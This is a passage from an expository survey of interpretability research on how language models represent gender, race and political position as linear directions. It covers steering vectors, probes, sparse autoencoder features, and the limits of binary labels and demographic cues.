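In current models, a word's activation depends on the sentence it appears in, so researchers now usually extract directions from whole prompts. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) did this for eight open models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences about people, which ChatGPT had written using words with masculine or feminine associations, and asked it to state the person's gender. In half the sentences, they replaced words like "she" with neutral ones, leaving only the associations as clues to gender.

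Cyberey and colleagues scored each prompt by the model's probability of answering with a female word minus its probability of answering with a male one. Scores above 0.05 counted as female, scores below −0.05 as male, and the rest as neutral. The ordinary mean-difference method counts every prompt in a group equally. They instead subtracted the neutral average from each activation and weighted the result by the prompt's score, so a prompt with a score of 0.9 counted nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. They then tested whether a new prompt's position along the direction predicted its score. The table gives the correlation at the layer they selected for each method.

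| Model | Mean difference | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high, and they hold across models from several companies. But the labels came from the models' own answers rather than from facts about the people described, and the directions worked better in later layers, where a model is closer to producing its answer. Such a direction could represent either the person's gender or the answer the model is about to give, "female" or "male". The researchers also pooled sentences that contained words like "she" with sentences that contained only stereotypes, so the overall correlation doesn't show whether the direction works equally well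 for both. For simplicity, they assumed that the models encode gender in one dimension, though they acknowledge that the concept is contested and multifaceted.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) looks for the parts of five search models that carry gender. These models turn queries and documents into vectors and match them. The gender signal enters with the gendered words, and a small set of attention heads in the late layers gathers it into the final vector. The same heads also carry information about whether the document's words match the query's, so switching them off would not remove gender alone. Gender and relevance may still have separate directions, since one head's output can contain many.

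### Gender features in a sparse autoencoder

To compute a mean difference, a researcher has to choose the two groups in advance. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, finds directions without such labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature's strength can't be negative, so a contrast like male and female tends to appear as two features rather than as the two ends of one. Researchers apply their own categories afterwards, when they look at which texts activate a feature and name it.

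Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, applied this to a small model whose training data they knew completely. They trained it on 37 novels (about 7.6 million tokens) by ten women, including Jane Austen, the Brontës and George Eliot. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its eight layers and ran 665 short prompts through the model. Each prompt had labels for one or more of eleven concepts. "The girl" was labelled female, and "His wife" was labelled female, male and marriage.

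For each feature, they ranked the prompts by how strongly each one activated the feature, then computed the average precision for each concept, which is 1 if all the prompts about that concept come first. A random ranking scores roughly the share of prompts that are about the concept. They assigned each feature to the concept it detected best and measured its selectivity, the fraction by which its best score exceeded its second best.

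| Concept | Features | Mean average precision | Mean selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 74 | 0.309 | 0.302 |
| Society | 77 | 0.309 | 0.293 |
| Female | 121 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| Marriage | 80 | 0.274 | 0.283 |
| Family | 77 | 0.274 | 0.138 |
| Wealth | 22 | 0.216 | 0.112 |

Mahran and Simbeck conclude that gendered categories gave the clearest detectors, while marriage and family overlapped more with other themes. The best feature, in layer 6, detected "male" with an average precision of 0.74 and was not matched to a second concept. Six of the seven best detectors were for "male" and the other was for "family". They tentatively suggest that "male" is more distinct because the novels take a woman's point of view and often describe men from outside.

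The table supports this better for some concepts than for others. Family and wealth features were clearly less selective than the others, but marriage features were slightly more selective than female ones, and "society" did as well as "male". The share of features with no second concept was about the same for female (10 of 121) as for male (6 of 74), so it is hard to argue that "female" was unusually entangled. Some of the overlap also comes from the labels, since a prompt like "His wife" is about both marriage and gender. Still, a few features detected "male" far better than any feature detected most of the other concepts.

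### How many gender features are there?

The number of features depends heavily on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, so the 121 female features and 74 male ones don't show that the model had more to represent about women.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders, with dictionaries of different sizes, on one four-layer language model that had learned from simple children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The dictionary with 1,000 features still had a feature for female words, but it no longer responded to "Lily" because that name now had its own feature. The language model was the same in both cases, but anyone who examined only the larger dictionary might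 think that the model didn't treat "Lily" as a girl's name.

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few active features. Suppose that "she" has the activation f, a general female direction, and "Lily" has the activation f + l, where l is whatever is particular to Lily. An autoencoder with the features f and l needs two active features to reconstruct "Lily", but an autoencoder with the features f and f + l needs only one. Both reconstruct the two activations perfectly, so training favours the second. The feature f then does not activate on "Lily", even though Lily's activation still contains f.

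*A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this effect, called feature absorption, and also describes a partial version in which the general feature still responds, but weakly. In feature splitting, the general feature disappears and several narrower ones replace it. Bussmann and colleagues cite an estimate that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements of roughly 1.5 to 3 features for each underlying one. Its method assumes 2.5, so it counts a feature as characteristic of a context if that feature is active in at least 40% (1/2.5) of the samples.

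A dictionary can also be too small. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a sparse autoencoder with fewer features than the model may merge features that tend to occur together. In novels where women appear mostly as wives, daughters and sisters, this could easily produce a single feature for women and family. Some of the entanglement that Mahran and Simbeck found may therefore come from their dictionaries, which had between 2,688 and 4,480 features per layer, rather than from the language model. A larger dictionary won't necessarily fix this. The same paper gives an artificial case in which 1,000 random features do better on the training objective than the best two-feature dictionary, so a better training score doesn't necessarily mean that the autoencoder has found more of the model's features.

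More than one set of features can reconstruct the same activation perfectly. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers a task in which a model has to keep track of two names. One can describe the activation for "Mary" with a single vector for that name, or with a vector for female names plus a correction for Mary. Both descriptions add up to the same activation, but only the second contains a gender feature.

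None of this is evidence against a gender direction. If "Lily" is f + l and "Sue" is f + s, both still contain f, and subtracting the average male activation from the average female one could still recover it. But it does mean that the number of gender features depends on the dictionary as well as the language model. As a remedy, Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries together, requiring, for example, the first few hundred features to reconstruct the activation without the others. This keeps general features from disappearing as the dictionary grows, and in their tests it considerably reduced absorption.

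### Which gender?

At least five things in or around a text can go by the name of gender:

- **Grammatical gender** is the class of a noun, which determines the form of its articles and adjectives. In Spanish, *luna* (moon) is feminine and *sol* (sun) is masculine.
- **The referent's gender** is that of the person the text is about.
- **The user's inferred gender** is the model's guess about the person writing to it.
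- **Stereotype** is the association of gender with other things, such as sewing or engineering.
- **Biological sex** is, on a common definition, a matter of whether an organism's body is organised to produce eggs or sperm.

These often differ. If a man asks a model in French about a doctor called Marie, the noun *médecin* is masculine, the doctor is a woman, and the user is a man. A direction that separates male from female examples in a dataset may track any of the five, or a mixture.

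The most direct test of whether two gender directions coincide compares grammatical gender with semantic gender. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French. In four encoders, which are language models that read a whole sentence at once rather than generating text, they calculated a grammatical direction as the mean difference between the masculine and feminine nouns. They then removed that direction from the activations and measured the effect along a separate semantic gender direction, derived from words associated with men and women. They did this for inanimate nouns and for 100 pairs of occupation words in each language, such as *actor* and *actriz*.

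Removing the grammatical gender direction shrank the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns by 93% on average, but occupation words such as *actor* and *actriz* kept 82% of theirs. This suggests that the grammatical and semantic directions overlap but are not the same. Some loss for the occupation words is expected, because *actor* and *actriz* also differ in grammatical gender.

However, the paper defines its two scores inconsistently. In one place it describes measuring the remaining gap along the grammatical direction, where every word would score zero once that direction is removed. Only the definition in terms of semantic gender fits the published numbers. The result also varied between models. With nouns in fixed template sentences, the occupation words kept 92% of their gap in a Spanish model but only 76% in one of the French tests.

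In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) compared writing style and names as cues to the user's gender. They took real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One version had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we", and the other was more direct. They also told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. In Llama-3.2-3B, linear probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both probes did best at layer 5.

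The paper's abstract describes style and names as encoded in the same representational space, while its analysis concludes that they occupy largely perpendicular parts of that space. The results don't establish either claim, because the researchers didn't report the angle between the two directions. The two signals could peak at the same layer without sharing a direction, and the style probe could work with both male and female names without the directions being perpendicular. A better test would be to train a probe on style and check whether it can tell male from female names when the style is held constant. If it could, the model would plausibly have combined the two cues into a guess about the user's gender; otherwise, the style probe would probably just be detecting hedging, which men do too.

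The difference between 98.8% and 71.7% is also less informative than it looks. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in the prompt, and the name came at the end. Llama's attention heads bring in information only from earlier tokens, so most of the activations in the average couldn't contain anything about the name. But the style could affect tokens throughout the prompt. The model's responses are separate evidence that style matters more. Prompts with features associated with women got simpler and less formal responses, whereas the names made virtually no difference.

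A language model might use one learned concept of gender both to choose pronouns and to answer questions about reproductive biology. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, can explain how gender relates to anisogamy, which is reproduction from two unlike sex cells, a large egg and a small sperm. This shows that the model has information connecting gender to reproductive biology, but not that it uses a single representation for both pronouns and biology. It could store information about eggs and pronouns separately and learn that the two go together.

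A shared concept of gender would help a model predict text, so there is some reason to expect it. In a text about an animal that lays eggs, "she" is a more likely next word, and a model that used one variable for both the animal's sex and the pronoun's gender wouldn't need to learn that link separately for each species. But training rewards a model only for predicting text, and many small, overlapping associations might predict nearly as well. A very small model could plausibly have only these associations, so failing to find a shared concept there would be little evidence about large models.

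Seahorses would make a good test case, because the male carries the eggs in a pouch and gives birth. A direction for biological sex should place a passage about a pregnant seahorse with the males, even if the passage has no pronouns and never uses the word "male", while a direction for gender stereotypes would probably place it with the females. If a direction fitted to "he" and "she" classified such passages correctly across many species, that would be decent evidence that pronouns and biology share a representation. Success on word pairs and prompts about people isn't evidence either way, because sex, pronouns and social role nearly always agree in those data.

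### What binary data build in

Nearly all the directions above come from data with two labels. In *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014) studied 14,464 Twitter users in the United States and showed what such data can hide. They inferred each user's gender from their first name and trained a classifier that predicted it from the words in the user's posts with 88% accuracy. They then grouped the users only by the words they used.

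Most of the resulting groups leaned strongly towards one gender, but groups with the same leaning could write about different things. One group that was 89% male wrote mostly about sport, and another that was 85% male wrote mostly about software. Some groups reversed the overall pattern. Standard dictionary words made up slightly less of women's writing than men's overall (74.2% against 74.9%), but in the group with the highest share of women (90%), the figure was 75.6%. A direction fitted to all the users would treat dictionary words as a slight sign of being male, which would be wrong for the women in that group.

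The classifier's mistakes were also related to the gender of people's friends. Women in the study had social networks that were 58% female on average, but the figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most typical of women, and 40% for the tenth it rated least typical. Bamman and colleagues suggest that people adapt their writing to their audience, and that gender emerges from many such choices rather than being their single cause. This is close to Sveinsdóttir's view that gender depends on context, although the correlation could also arise because people choose friends who already write as they do.

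Bamman and colleagues conclude that an analysis that starts with two categories becomes "a house of mirrors", which can only find evidence for two categories. This is true of the labels, since a two-way classifier can never return a third gender, but it is a bit too strong about the method as a whole. A two-way classifier can fail, or give middling scores, and they learned from the people for whom theirs did. Their own groups also relied on percentages of men and women based on first names, so they could find several ways of writing like a man or a woman but could not identify anyone who was neither.

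The same limitation persists in recent work on activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) represents gender with pairs such as "grandpa" and "grandma" or "groom" and "bride", much as Bolukbasi's group did nine years earlier. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) is more inclusive because it sorts individual units of a model by whether they respond to masculine, feminine or gender-neutral text. But gender-neutral text isn't necessarily about non-binary people. "They" may refer to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know or mention, or to someone who is neither a man nor a woman. ALL group that mixes these uses can't show whether a model distinguishes them.

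There is more evidence about how models write than about what they represent. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that models are less likely to misgender people who use "he" or "she" than people who use other pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that models sometimes replace "they" with a binary pronoun. It also notes that models often split neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze") into fragments, because they are too rare to have their own tokens. A researcher can subtract the activation for "she" from the activation for "he", but "xe" may be two tokens, neither of which means anything alone. A probe for neopronouns might therefore do badly because of this splitting, even if the model has the concept.

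Researchers also can't assume that the middle of a male–female axis is neutral. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid words in sentences from novels and had RoBERTa, an encoder, predict them. In general fiction, when the hidden word was "person" or "people", 14.9% of the model's suggestions were masculine and 7.5% were feminine. When it was "woman" or "women", 16.8% were masculine, compared with 8.2% that were feminine when it was "man" or "men". These figures describe the model's predictions rather than its activations, but they suggest that ordinary neutral words may sit nearer the male end of the axis.

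Comparing three averages instead of two could show whether a third group needs a second dimension. Suppose that texts about women average (1, 0) and texts about men average (3, 0). If texts about non-binary people average (2, 0), they lie on the line between the other two and one axis is enough. If they average (2, 2), they lie off that line but still score 2 on the male–female axis, so a study that measured only that axis would get the same result in both cases. The texts would have to match in other respects, because otherwise the second coordinate might only reflect that texts about non-binary people tend to be more recent or to discuss gender more.

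## Is there one race direction, or one for each way of signalling race?

Users may reveal or suggest their race by saying that they are Black, giving a surname that is more common among Black Americans, or writing in African American English. If a model keeps a single estimate of the user's race, each of these cues should move it. But the model could have separate directions for statements, names and dialect, with different effects on what it writes. One way to find out is to fit a direction to one kind of cue and test it on another.

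### From self-description to surnames

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran this test on four open models: Magistral (French), Qwen3 (Chinese), and GPT-OSS and OLMo2 (both American). They wrote 2,500 short dialogues in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each dialogue also mentions someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "rich". They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages, then trained a linear probe for each attribute at every layer, using the activation of the last token.

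For race, a probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random Black user above a random White one, and guessing gives 0.5. The probes had AUCs above 0.98 on all three attributes in the three larger models, and above 0.92 in OLMo2, which has only a billion parameters. A non-linear probe did no better on OLMo2.

The researchers then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name. They took 50 surnames common among Black people and 50 common among White people from US Census records, and wrote 25 prompts for each surname. In Magistral, the race probe separated the two sets of surnames with an AUC of 0.984, and the gender probe did about as well on first names (0.989). The other models gave similar results. The researchers had trained the probes only on explicit statements, which didn't show which surnames go with which group, so the link between surnames and race must come from the model.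 This is the best evidence that two kinds of cue share a race direction.

Other things that users mention also move activations along this direction. In an earlier survey, 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, such as sports and kinds of music, on scales of gender, race and class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished by race and checked whether the probe put them in the same order, which guessing would do about half the time.

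| Item the user mentions | GPT-OSS | Magistral | Qwen3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 100% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Music | 78% | 83% | 72% | 94% |
| Sports | 81% | 81% | 90% | 55% |
| Vehicles | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Clothes | 74% | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| Jobs | 81% | 58% | 58% | 71% |
| Food | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

In GPT-OSS, for example, rap was at the Black end of the list of music and opera at the White end. Someone who likes rap hasn't stated their race, so a high score on this direction may reflect anything from an explicit statement of race to a stereotype.

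The AUC also measures only how well the probe ranks the two groups. Suppose that explicit statements score +10 for Black users and −10 for White users, while surnames score −5 for Black users and −6 for White users. The AUC for surnames would be 1, but a cut-off at 0 would class everyone who gave a surname as White. The result for surnames is therefore compatible with a model that barely reacts to them.

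The study also reports an effect on career advice, but for gender rather than race. The researchers gave GPT-5 a note, presented as a memory from an earlier conversation, about which sport the user played, and asked it to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. According to the paper, it recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% when it was associated with women. (A caption describes both figures as shares of stereotypical recommendations, which would mean the second refers to female jobs.) When users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5's activations, so this experiment doesn't connect the advice to a direction. For race, the evidence that the direction affects the output comes from steering the model's guess about where the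 user's parents were born.

### Do different cues change the answers in the same way?

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, compared four kinds of cue by their effect on a model's answers. By "demographic probing" they mean prompting a model with such cues; they didn't train probes on activations. They started with questions about health, salaries and the law, such as whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss, and signalled the user's race in one of these ways:

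- **Name:** a note, standing for the model's memory of the user, gives a first name such as Tyrone.
- **Explicit label:** the same kind of note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.
- **Dialogue history:** the question follows an earlier conversation between a model and an American of the relevant race and gender.
- **Dialect:** the question itself is in African American English ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days"). GPT-5 nano did the translation and a native speaker checked it.

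This gave about 14.8 million prompts, which they used to test Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The models had to answer with "yes", "no" or a salary in dollars.

For each question, the researchers took the average answer with a cue and subtracted the average without one. This gave each combination of cue and race a list of shifts, one per question. They correlated these lists with each other and averaged the correlations over the models. A correlation of 1 means that the shifts rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

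| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, dialogue histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialogue histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, average across different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

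The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled did. The patterns for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.99 when race was signalled by names or dialogue histories, and 0.89 when it was signalled by explicit labels. Dialect has no White version here, because the questions without any cue were already in Standard American English.

A model with a single race variable could still produce this pattern, because the format of each cue may also affect the answers. A one-line note about the user and an earlier conversation may each have an effect regardless of what they suggest about race. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this could matter. They give the change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, for four questions.

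| User and cue | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, name | +4 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| White, name | +2 | −2 | +4 | −4 |
| Black, dialogue history | +4 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| White, dialogue history | +2 | +4 | −2 | −4 |

The correlation between Black and White users is 0.8 under either cue, while the correlation between the two cues is only 0.1 for users of the same race. Yet race has exactly the same effect under both cues. Subtracting the White row from the Black row gives +2, −2, −2, +2 for both names and dialogue histories. The correlations differ because the format has a larger effect than race. Correlating these differences between Black and White users would be a better test of whether race has a similar effect under both cues. The format may also help explain why names and explicit labels give fairly similar results, since both are given in the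 same kind of note.

Correlations also have the opposite weakness, because they ignore any constant gap. If a model said "yes" five percentage points more often to White users on every question, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for Black and White users, and this comparison is harder to explain away. Names and dialogue histories gave almost no average difference, but dialect and explicit labels often did. On the same legal questions, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others. A researcher who tested only one cue could have reported either result as the model's racial bias, depending on the cue.

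Part of the explanation may be that Llama can infer little about race from most of the cues. The researchers asked it to identify each user's race from the prompt, with "unknown" as an option. It correctly identified 99.4% of the Black users whose race was stated outright. For dialect the figure was 14.8%, for names it ranged from about 5% to 11.5% depending on the list, and for dialogue histories it was below 2%. In nearly all the other cases it answered White. These results can be consistent with the AUC of 0.984 for surnames in Magistral. That figure comes from a different model and different names, and it measures only the ranking. Llama could rank names correctly while putting most of them on the White side of its cut-off.

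Cues also differ in ways that have nothing to do with race. Adding a dialogue history raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while translating the prompt into dialect lowered it by about two-thirds of a grade. Reading level predicted the answers even after the researchers controlled for race. In the same analysis, the race that Llama guessed predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. One would expect this if the model had a single estimate of race that some cues changed a lot and others hardly at all. But this is only a correlation, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that the guesses aren't direct evidence of internal representations.

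Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found a similar difference between names and labels in another task. They asked five open models to describe themselves as members of various groups. The descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name like "Ms. Garcia" than when it used a label like "a Hispanic woman". In this task the model was playing the person rather than answering her, so it may have relied on different representations. Still, the two studies together are good evidence that researchers can't substitute one cue for another. Neither study examined activations, which would be needed to tell whether the cues share a direction.

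### Directions learned from different cues

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined activations on sentences from clinical notes. Some sentences state a patient's race directly ("42 yo AA female", where AA stands for African American), while others only hint at it by mentioning a language or a country of origin. The researchers trained separate probes on the direct and indirect mentions at the final layer of three models. To interpret each probe's direction, they multiplied it by the vectors the model uses to choose its next word and looked at which words scored highest.

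In Llama-3.1-8B, the direct-mention direction for Black patients favoured words like "black" and "African", while the indirect one favoured "Haiti", "Caribbean" and "Bahamas". The indirect direction for White patients favoured "Russia", "Kremlin" and "Putin" because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in the dataset, not because the model generally associated White people with Russia. All three models gave similar results. The probes had found whatever separated the groups in these notes, as the mean-difference direction did with the engineers and nurses.

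Different models can also infer different races from the same cue. Given only the indirect mentions and asked whether each patient was White, Black or Asian, Llama classed 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made that mistake 27 times. Mistral-7B made it only 4 times, but more often classed White patients as Black.

Hu and colleagues conclude that racial concepts are spread over many internal units and divide into facets such as labels, geography and language. The spread across units is compatible with a single race direction, because a direction can combine any number of units. The facets matter more, but they are also compatible with a shared direction. Suppose a model's representations of Black and White users differ by (1, 1, 0) when names signal race and by (1, 0, 1) when dialect does. The first coordinate represents race, and the other two are specific to names and to dialect.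 Probes trained separately on the two cues would find directions 60 degrees apart, and a researcher might well report two race directions. Yet the direction from names would still separate the dialects, because both differences include the first coordinate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result for surnames and Hu and colleagues' result for clinical notes could therefore both hold for the same model.

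In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2025) found that linear classifiers trained to detect mentions of racial groups transferred poorly to dialect. When applied to tweets to tell African American English from "white" English, they scored 0.08 on F1. This measure combines how many of the relevant texts a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Correlations with the labels were also low, so a badly placed cut-off probably doesn't fully explain the result.

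But a comment that mentions Black people is often not by a Black person, and a comment written in African American English may not be about Black people. The classifiers had learned about the people mentioned in a text, but Schröder's group tested them on who wrote it, so they could fail even if the model represented the writer's race very accurately. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem by training on what users say about themselves. Applying their race probe, without retraining, to matched questions in African American and Standard American English would be a much fairer test of whether dialect shares the direction.

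Such a probe would still measure only some of what people mean by race. Mills lists self-description, presumed ancestry and culture as separate criteria. A statement of one's race is evidence of the first, a surname of the second and a dialect of the third. Not all speakers of African American English are Black, as Tonneau and colleagues point out, and not all Black Americans speak it. A model that represented dialect somewhat separately from self-description might therefore be accurate.

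### What the labels measure

Race may simply be harder for a linear probe to detect than gender. Schröder and colleagues (2025) found that the linear concepts they learned for gender and religion correlated better with the labels than those for race and disability. A natural next step would be to test whether a non-linear classifier does better.

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, compared linear classifiers with small neural networks on eight datasets and a wide range of models. They averaged the last layer's activations over each text and trained both kinds of classifier to detect which groups the text was about (or, for one dataset, its dialect). The linear classifier did very slightly better overall, by about 8% of a standard deviation, but the network did better on two of the datasets, including the one on dialect. When trained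 on one dataset and tested on another, the network had no general advantage, though it did better when trained on Jigsaw, by far the largest dataset.

Scores varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the linear classifier's range across model families. The measure is nearly the same as the average precision Mahran and Simbeck used for their features, and a perfect score is again 1.

| Dataset | What the labels record | Score |
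|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Gender, from the pronouns in a biography | 0.97–1.00 |
| WinoQueer | Groups in statements of anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes | 0.99–1.00 |
| StereoSet | Groups in stereotyped statements | 0.54–0.99 |
| TwitterAAE | African American English in tweets | 0.50–0.94 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Groups in stereotyped statements | 0.24–0.80 |
| Jigsaw | Any mention of a group in online comments | 0.16–0.60 |
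| SBIC | Groups targeted by hate speech | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Groups targeted by hate speech | 0.11–0.23 |

These scores don't rank how well the models represent each group, because the crowdworkers who labelled SBIC and ImplicitHate marked a group only if the text attacked it. A classifier that perfectly detected every text about Black people would be marked wrong on each one that wasn't hostile. As with average precision, the scores also depend on how common a group is. A score of 0.2 is useless if a fifth of the texts mention the group but respectable if one in a hundred does. Schröder and colleagues saw no clear relation between scores and group size, and suspect that the differences in labelling hide any such effect.

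The near-perfect scores on BIOS are also easy to explain. The gender labels come from pronouns in the text, so the classifier only has to recover which pronouns the text contained. OpenAI's embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, generally did best on the other datasets but, surprisingly, did no better than guessing on dialect. The researchers suggest that information about dialect may not survive to the last layer of those models. That information would be of little use for search, for instance, since two people who ask the same question in different dialects usually want the same documents.

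*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that predicted, from hospital discharge summaries, whether patients had reported their race as White or as Black. The best feature responded to references to African Americans. Its AUC was 0.63 in one Gemma model and 0.72 in a larger one, far below the 0.98 for users who state their race. The paper calls this a strong correlation, which overstates the result. But the low scores may reflect what doctors write down more than what the models represent, because no feature could recover a patient's race from a summary that contains no hint of it.

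### More than two groups

Nearly all the studies of names and dialect compare only Black and White people. With more groups, there may be no single race direction, even if the model represents race well. Suppose that texts about Black, Asian and White people have average activations of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 0). The direction from White to Black is (1, 0). It separates those two groups well, but texts about Asian and White people both score 0 on it.

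Schröder and colleagues (2025) gave each group its own vector, the group's average minus the mean of all the groups' averages. Here that mean is (2, 2), so the vectors are (4, −2) for Black, (−2, 4) for Asian and (−2, −2) for White. Such vectors always add up to zero, so any two of these determine the third. Three groups therefore need at most two dimensions, and k groups at most k − 1. The same limit applies to the probes that Hu and colleagues trained on four racial groups in another dataset. The probes have one direction per group, but adding the same vector to all four would leave every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between the directions affect the predictions, and these span at most three dimensions.

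Could a model save space by putting three groups on a line? At the last layer, this would limit what it could say. Recall that each word's probability is proportional to exp(c · w), with c for the context and w for the word. Suppose that the vector for "Latino" lies exactly halfway between those for "Black" and "White". Then c · w for "Latino" is the average of the other two, and so

P(Latino) = √(P(Black) × P(White)).

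If the output vectors for "Black", "Latino" and "White" lie on a line, with "Latino" halfway between the other two, then when "Black" has a probability of 0.4 and "White" has 0.1, "Latino" has 0.2. "Latino" can never be the most likely of the three in any context. Moving its vector off the line removes this restriction but requires a second dimension. The restriction doesn't apply to earlier layers, because later layers could still pick out a band in the middle of a line.

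Park and colleagues developed a general account of such categories, with mammal, bird, reptile and fish as the standard example. They give each value of the category its own vector and represent the category as the shape with these vectors as its corners. In the first version of their paper, they stated that simple categories form simplices, which are shapes with as many dimensions as their corners allow, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. The abstract of the published version uses the broader term "polytope", which also covers four corners lying flat in a square. Their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, gives a condition under which the shape must be a simplex. For any set of probabilities over the values, some context must lead the model to assign exactly those probabilities. Three words on a line fail this condition because no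 context makes the middle one most likely.

There is some evidence of this shape outside the original examples. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that three languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, with related languages closer together. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes a possible reason. Networks trained to classify tend to move their categories to the corners of a simplex at the final layer, and predicting the next word is a kind of classification.

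However, finding a simplex proves very little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated objects, and these formed simplices too. So did real animal categories when the researchers replaced the model's trained word vectors with random ones. This happens because three random points in a space of 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie on one line, and four will almost never lie in one plane. Kiho Park replied that the contribution on this point was to define vectors that have a length as well as a direction, from which the shapes follow. That addresses the mathematics, but a tetrahedron formed by "Black", "Asian", "Latino" and "White" still wouldn't be evidence that a model had learned those categories, because four arbitrary lists of words would form one too.

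A more informative test than the shape would be to locate the corners using people who state their race, then see where names and dialects fall. If a surname common among Asian Americans moved the activation towards the Asian corner, and not just away from the White one, the model would be representing racial groups the same way for surnames and stated race. A Black–White probe can't distinguish these two outcomes, however high its AUC.

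## Is there a left–right direction?

Racial groups have no natural order, so a model may need several dimensions to represent them. But people already describe political views as positions on a line from left to right, so a model trained on political commentary might well have learned that line. This is hard to confirm because researchers usually look for the line with labels that already form one.

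### Predicting how members of Congress vote

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna (a version of Llama-2 trained further). As labels, they used DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists use to measure how liberal or conservative members of Congress are.

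DW-NOMINATE estimates lawmakers' positions from their votes alone. It assumes that each lawmaker has a position, that each vote is a choice between two outcomes that also have positions, and that lawmakers usually vote for the nearer outcome. It then searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. If Ann alone votes for one bill, Ann and Bob vote for a second, Ann, Bob and Carol vote for a third, and Dan opposes all three, then putting the four on a line in that order explains every vote, whatever the bills were about. Real votes don't fit a line this well, so the procedure can use more than one dimension. Kim's group used only the first, which runs from −1 to 1 and which political scientists usually interpret as liberal to conservative, so their label was already one-dimensional before they looked inside any model.

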